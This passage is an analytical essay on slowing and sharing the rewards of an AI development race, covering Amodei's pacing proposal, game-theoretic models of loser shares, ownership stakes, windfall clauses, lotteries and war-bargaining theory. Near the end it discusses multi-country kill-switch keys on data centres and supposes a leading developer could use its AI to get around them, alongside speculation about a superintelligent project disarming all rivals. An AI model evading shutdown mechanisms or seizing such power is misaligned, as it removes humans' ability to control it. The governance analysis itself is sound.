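In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait far too short and wants development to stop. He optimistically supposes that Anthropic would train six more generations of Claude once AI began to improve itself rapidly. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. In Gan's model, a delay of about 12 to 18 months lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent when all developers share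 it. The real effect would be smaller if companies did other useful work while they waited.

Enforcement remains uncertain. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports independent audits but doubts that written risk reports would constrain a company that wanted to manipulate them. He also says that the companies have given evaluators only part of the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who can't see a company's unreleased models or how it uses them can't confirm that the company is observing a waiting period.

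Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would avoid arguments over quotas, because every developer's quota would be zero. But it would create the strongest temptation to cheat, since even a small secret project would have no competition. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

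For the same reason, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and to prevent the theft of American models. At Washington in 1922, Japan accepted a lower naval rank in return for a promise about fortifications. Export controls, by contrast, are meant to keep China behind without its consent, so China would have no reason to slow down as well.

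The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's first response was to dismiss Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. President Trump also rejected a slowdown. American companies could still slow down on their own while their lead over China felt safe, but each month of delay would shrink that lead unless China slowed down too.

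## Whether a prize that cannot be split can still be shared

Limits and quotas restrict how hard developers compete. Governments or the developers themselves could instead change the reward by promising part of it to the losers. This may be possible even if the prize is indivisible, meaning that it loses its value or can't exist when split, because contestants can divide claims on its income. Under unitization, the owners of an oil field divided claims on its revenue, and a company could receive a tenth of the money without having a working well on its land. Contestants can also divide claims on the income from a patent or a company.

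Sharing the reward also reduces the need to measure effort. The two laboratories in the earlier example each spent 25 to compete for a prize of 100, and had a strong reason to break an agreement to spend 1. If the winner had to pay the loser 25, each would spend 12.5. If the payment were 48, each would spend 1 and neither would gain by spending more, so nobody would have to count chips or inspect data centres. The winner would instead be tempted to cheat after the race, when it could keep an extra 48 by refusing to pay.

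### How much the loser must get

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for the follower's share. In that model, the leader pays I to deploy a system that is safe with probability π, and an unsafe system costs each of the two states D. Neither state would deploy before the system was valuable enough to benefit the two together if the follower received at least:

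S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

With I at 1, π at 0.8 and D at 50, the expected damage to each state is 10 and S* is 10/21, or about 48 percent. The table, calculated from Tan's formulas, shows the effects of smaller shares.

| Follower's share | A state would rather lead than follow if the system is worth more than | The leader breaks even if the system is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 13.75 |
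| 10% | 1.6 | 15.3 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 18.3 |
| 40% | 6.25 | 22.9 |
| 48% (10/21) | 26.25 | 26.25 |
| 50% | It would never rather lead | 27.5 |

Giving the follower a quarter of the prize only raises the first threshold from 1.25 to 2.5. The leader loses that quarter, so it needs a more valuable system to break even. As a result, the range of values at which a state would deploy at an expected loss is wider than with no sharing. The two thresholds meet only when the shares are almost equal.

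The necessary share falls as the system becomes safer. If it were 99 percent likely to be safe, a quarter would be enough. By the same reasoning, with three states instead of two, each follower would need about 32 percent, leaving the leader about 35. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model is less demanding, since a third of the prize is enough to make two teams that know neither team's capability choose complete safety. Their teams can remove all the danger by working more slowly, while Tan's states can only decide whether to deploy a system that is already dangerous.

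If the split were exactly equal, the follower would receive as much as the leader without paying to deploy the system. Each state would then rather wait for the other, and both might wait even when the system was safe and useful. Tan thinks some delay is acceptable, because people can recover from a late benefit but perhaps not from a catastrophe. Since nobody knows the values of D and π, he would rather set the share too high than too low.

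A state that expects to win may refuse a nearly equal split. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of winning a prize of 100. If the race were harmless, racing would be worth 80 before costs, while an agreement that gave the winner 52 and the loser 48 would be worth about 51. If the race would destroy the prize half the time, racing would be worth only 40, and the state would do better to share, provided that sharing made the prize safe.

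### Ownership stakes

Shares in a company resemble an oil owner's claim on a unit. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that investors around the world be able to buy shares in them. In one version, a single American company leads, and even rival governments may buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Bostrom hopes that rivals who stand to profit from the company's success will have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. He would also rather rely on property law, which courts and investors already know how to use, than on a new institution for AGI.

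Suppose a foreign laboratory buys 20 percent of its American rival, and both still compete for the prize of 100. The foreign laboratory now gains something even if it loses, so it cuts its spending from 25 to about 20. The American laboratory spends almost as much as before, because its other owners still want to win just as much. If each laboratory owned 20 percent of the other, both would spend about 19. Stakes of that size slow the race, but they are far below the 48 percent in Tan's example.

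Bostrom doesn't claim that shares would stop China from building its own AGI. The American government might restrict sales of the most capable systems, and a foreign shareholder would then get dividends but not the technology. He thinks shares might make rivals' projects smaller or less urgent, and might be decisive if everyone could see that racing was extremely dangerous. In a preamble for readers of the LessWrong forum, Bostrom called the proposal "basically the status quo". Many people can already invest in AI developers or in companies that own parts of them.

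Profits and control can be divided separately. Bostrom imagines three classes of shares with the same claim on profits but with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class, while the classes with more votes might go only to founders, or to people from countries that had accepted common rules for AI. If a company had 1,000 shares, of which 900 had one vote, 99 had ten and one had 1,000, the owner of that last share would get 0.1 percent of the profits and about 35 percent of the votes. This could satisfy investors who want money, but a government that feared American control would gain little from owning one-vote shares.

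Money may also be easier to share than many models assume. Bostrom points out that if AI eventually made the resources of space available, someone who owned 1,000 galaxies could give every living person about ten solar systems by donating 0.1 percent. A tiny share would then meet almost any material need. But people also want some things only because they have more of them than others do, and no amount of wealth can give everyone more than everyone else. Bostrom adds that promises of galaxies may sound too unreal to reassure a government in a race, whereas it can watch the value of its shares rise.

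### Payments promised in advance

A company could also promise to give away part of its reward. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits that they couldn't have made without a breakthrough that transformed the economy. A company may accept such a clause more easily than a tax on its present income, since it would owe nothing unless it made profits that large.

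The donations would benefit humanity broadly, and some would go towards reducing the harm that the company's AI caused. Tan uses the term differently, for a treaty that pays the losing rival. Paying the loser reduces spending on the race much more than donating to the public does. If the winner of the prize of 100 donated 40 to the public, each laboratory would spend 15. If it paid the 40 to the loser, each would spend 5. Both payments reduce what the winner keeps, but the second also increases what the loser receives. A clause that pays the public may still be fairer, because people who never entered the race would bear much of the risk.

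Promising money to losers can also attract more competitors. Suppose entering the race costs 15. If two laboratories were already competing, a third would expect to earn about 11, less than the cost of entry, so it would stay out. If every entrant were sure of a third of the prize, the newcomer would make a profit of 18, and the original laboratories would each get a third instead of a half. The parties would therefore have to decide who was entitled to a share before announcing the payments.

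Rewards for partial success can make matters worse. In *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2020) model a contest in which every team pays for its research, whether it wins or not. They find that an intermediate prize, such as the profits from a useful system that falls short of AGI, raises the probability that somebody builds AGI.

Unlike a loser's share, an intermediate prize is something a team must compete for. If the two laboratories' spending also determined who won an extra 30 for reaching a milestone, each would spend 32.5 instead of 25. A guaranteed payment of 30 from the winner to the loser would reduce each laboratory's spending to 10. Profits from today's AI products are closer to the milestone prize, because a company usually has to keep improving its models to earn them. Naudé and Dimitri recommend taxing AI and using government purchases to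 influence research, partly to make the race less rewarding.

### Letting late inventors into the market

Patent law could make losing less costly without requiring the winner to pay anyone. A company that develops an invention independently usually can't sell it if someone else already has the patent. *The Independent Invention Defence in Intellectual Property* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2002) argues for letting such companies into the market. Being first would then be worth less, so fewer companies would rush to duplicate one another's research, and customers would pay less.

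Companies might not pay for original research if they couldn't recover its cost. Maurer and Scotchmer think the first inventor could still do so if independent invention cost rivals at least about half as much. In a simplified example, an invention costs one company $10 million, and a rival could repeat the work for $5 million. The first company could sell the rival a licence for nearly $5 million, because the licence would save the rival from repeating the research. If the first company also earned about $5 million from its own sales, it would recover its costs.

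*On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races* (Denicolò and Franzoni, 2010) also considers whether late inventors should share the market. It treats this as a trade-off that varies between industries, because competition lowers prices but also reduces the reward for research. People who fear an AI catastrophe would see part of that drawback as a benefit, since they want research to slow down.

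AI developers already compete under something like this rule. OpenAI can't stop Anthropic from selling a model with similar abilities just because OpenAI had one first. A government could preserve this by refusing to give one company exclusive rights, or by preventing the leader from buying its rivals. But a patent holder can exclude others only because the law allows it, so a government can let them in by changing the law. Changing the law would not open the market if a leader could stop its rivals by its own power.

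### Lotteries and open publication

The parties could also agree to draw lots for a prize they couldn't divide. In Gan's baseline, a lottery reduced the probability of catastrophe to 12 percent, because being first no longer improved anyone's chances of getting the prize.

A lottery would also need a closed list of entrants. When the American government allocated mobile phone licences by lottery in the 1980s, it received hundreds of thousands of applications, many from people who had no plans to run a phone company. And a state that could lose its independence would probably much prefer half of the power to an even chance of all or none of it.

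Open publication shares the knowledge that could produce a lead, instead of sharing the reward. In Gan's ideal case, every developer publishes its findings on AI capabilities immediately. They all build on the same work and reach each stage together, so a developer can't improve its chance of winning by doing more research.

Immediate publication also makes developers take more of the danger into account. Suppose three developers work separately and the prize is awarded by lottery. If one does enough extra research to finish a month sooner, it gains the whole month, while its rivals bear two thirds of the added risk to the industry. If the three share their findings, the same research adds the same danger but lets each of them finish only a third of a month sooner, so a developer would have to add three times as much danger to save itself a full month. It therefore slows down as much as it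 would under the best common rule, and the probability of catastrophe falls to about 6 percent.

Gan gives three reasons why real publication would achieve less:

- Developers would publish late. A developer that waited four months could build up a lead of four months, which would raise its chance of winning against two level rivals from 33 to 40 percent in the baseline.
- They would keep some research private, and would again have a reason to hurry with that part.
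- Foreign rivals could read the findings too, and the model leaves them out. If only American companies shared their work, they would need some way to keep foreign companies from seeing it.

Publication might also help criminals. Gan's calculation includes only the hazard of developers losing control of their own systems, so it leaves out people who would use published methods for computer attacks or weapons. Publishing safety research would be less dangerous, but it would not remove the advantage of being first.

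### Fearon and Powell on indivisible prizes

Political scientists have asked a similar question about war. War destroys lives and property, so both sides should prefer a peaceful settlement that gives each what it could expect from fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, shows that such settlements exist under very broad conditions and asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one.

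Suppose two states want a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10, so each expects 40 from fighting. Both would therefore prefer any division that gives each more than 40. If they can't divide the territory, one could take it and pay the other 50. Game Theory 101's *Issue Indivisibility* uses the examples of an island and a throne, and concludes that because such payments are possible, indivisibility can cause war in theory but not in practice. States have traded territory for money, as France did when it sold Louisiana to the United States in 1803.

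Fearon puts more weight on two other causes of war. States have private information about their strength and reasons to lie about it, much like the oil companies that disagreed about the Prentice field. They may also be unable to commit to a settlement that both prefer to war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that an indivisible prize is an example of this second cause. Even if the states could neither divide the territory nor pay for it, they could toss a coin. Each would expect 50 from the toss, which is better than the 40 it expects from war. But the state that lost the toss would have nothing and could still expect 40 from fighting, so it would have a reason to ignore the result. The coin toss fails because neither state can commit to accepting a loss.

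Powell's argument matters for AI because dividing the prize is only part of the problem. The parties can devise shares, payments or lotteries for almost any prize, but they also need a reason to believe that the winner will still honour the agreement after it has won.

### Whether the winner would pay

Courts can give the winner a reason to share when the prize is market leadership. A company that withheld its shareholders' dividends or broke a windfall clause could lose a lawsuit, and the government could seize its assets if it ignored the judgment. Military advantage is harder to share, and lasting control is the hardest. In the military case, no court can reliably enforce a treaty against a powerful state, but other states can still respond.

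Forethought's *AGI and World Government* speculates that the first project to develop superintelligence might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army quickly and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. It might then return some power, for example by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but the project would decide whether to do so. A 48 percent share in the earlier formula would be worth nothing to a follower who expected the leader to refuse to share power.

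The leader could pay its rivals before it won, and they could keep the money whatever happened later. But it couldn't spend the prize before winning it, and a company worth $1 trillion can't hand over $100 trillion in advance. It could give its rivals shares, but the value of those shares would again depend on whether it respected shareholders' rights after winning.

This problem can be large enough to cause a war. Suppose two states dispute a resource that yields 10 a year, and each values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, so all present and future income is worth 100 today. One state has an even chance of winning the whole resource in a war now. The war would cost it 10, so fighting is worth 40. If its rival will be unbeatable next year, the rival can offer it all of this year's income but can't credibly promise any later payment. The state would get 10 by accepting and 40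 by fighting, so it attacks.

If the same state's chance of winning would fall only from 50 to 45 percent, it could still expect 35 from a war next year, which is worth 31.5 today. Adding a payment of 10 this year makes waiting slightly better than fighting now. Powell connects this kind of war to large and rapid shifts in power. When power shifts slowly, the stronger side can make a series of payments, and the weaker side can still respond if the payments stop.

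A limit on the speed of AI research could therefore make a sharing agreement easier to keep. If each new model gave its developer only a small advantage, rivals could exchange models, chips or money at every stage and stop if the other side didn't provide its share. Publishing research works the same way, since nobody can take back a finding that others have read. The agreement would be in danger if one developer believed the next step would be decisive, because it would then have the strongest reason to keep that step secret, even if it had faithfully shared the earlier ones.

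### Joint control and retaliation

Governments could instead own the winning project together, so that no single state would have a prize to hand over. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and its rules would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Each country's share of the votes would depend on how much it had invested.

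Joint control suits states that race mainly out of fear. A state that wants to dominate everyone can't share that goal with a rival, but two states that each want to avoid domination can both succeed. They may care less about a joint project's profits than about the power to stop it from being used against them. Votes alone wouldn't give them that power, because a country that had most of the votes, or all the computers on its territory, could ignore the others when the project was about to succeed.

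Bostrom suggests spreading a company's data centres across several countries. If the American government broke its promises to foreign shareholders, the host countries could seize the computers as a last resort. He also mentions a system of keys that would let a certain number of countries, acting together, disable the hardware remotely.

The host countries can secure a share only as large as the loss they can threaten. If they could take away 30 percent of the prize's value, the winner would pay them up to 30 percent to avoid that loss, but would refuse to pay 48. The threat would also have to keep working after the winner gained power. A company with a large lead might move its best models to computers at home, or use its AI to get around the keys, and then stop paying.

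It is also difficult to choose how many keys a shutdown should require. If any one of five countries could shut down the computers, each could demand money not to. If four had to agree, the winner would need only two friendly countries among the five to escape punishment. An agreement between the United States and China would probably have to let either act alone, because neither would trust its safety to a vote. Each would then have to accept that the other could stop the project by mistake or for political advantage.

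Some states can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and a winner that remained vulnerable to them would have good reason to keep its promises. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to remove that vulnerability. If he is right, the losers would lose their ability to retaliate just when the promised payments came due. If Fearon's doubts about this are justified, the loser would remain dangerous enough to bargain, but winning the race would not bring lasting control.

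### When no division suits everyone

Even owners who trusted one another to pay might not find a division they all preferred. Libecap and Smith (2001), in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*, study oil fields that also contain a valuable amount of gas. They show that the owners may be able to improve on every plan for a unit by operating separately or under some other arrangement. A regulator who forced them into a unit would then harm at least one of them.

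This could happen, for example, if the owners disagree about what each substance is worth. Suppose one company owns a field's oil and another its gas, and a unit would raise the value of both by 10 percent. The first company thinks the oil is worth 70 and the gas 30, while the second thinks the opposite. Both expect the unit to be worth 110, and each wants at least 70 of it, so their demands add up to at least 140. They could avoid the argument if each kept the revenue from its own substance. But the oil company would then want to leave the gas underground to maintain pressure, while the gas company would want to sell it.

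The prize in an AI race also has several parts. A company might care most about revenue, while its government cares about military power and a rival government cares about its own survival. A fixed percentage of the profits would leave both governments dissatisfied. Different priorities can also help negotiators, because each party can give up what it values least. The Washington negotiators, for example, combined a lower tonnage for Japan with limits on fortifications. A government might likewise accept a small share of AI revenue in return for inspections or a guarantee that it could keep its own systems.

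Such exchanges work only if the parts can be separated. An AI system that designs medicines and runs factories might also plan military operations, so a country given the system for its economy would also gain some of its military power. Oklahoma could force unwilling owners into a unit once enough of the others had agreed, but nobody has that authority over the United States and China.
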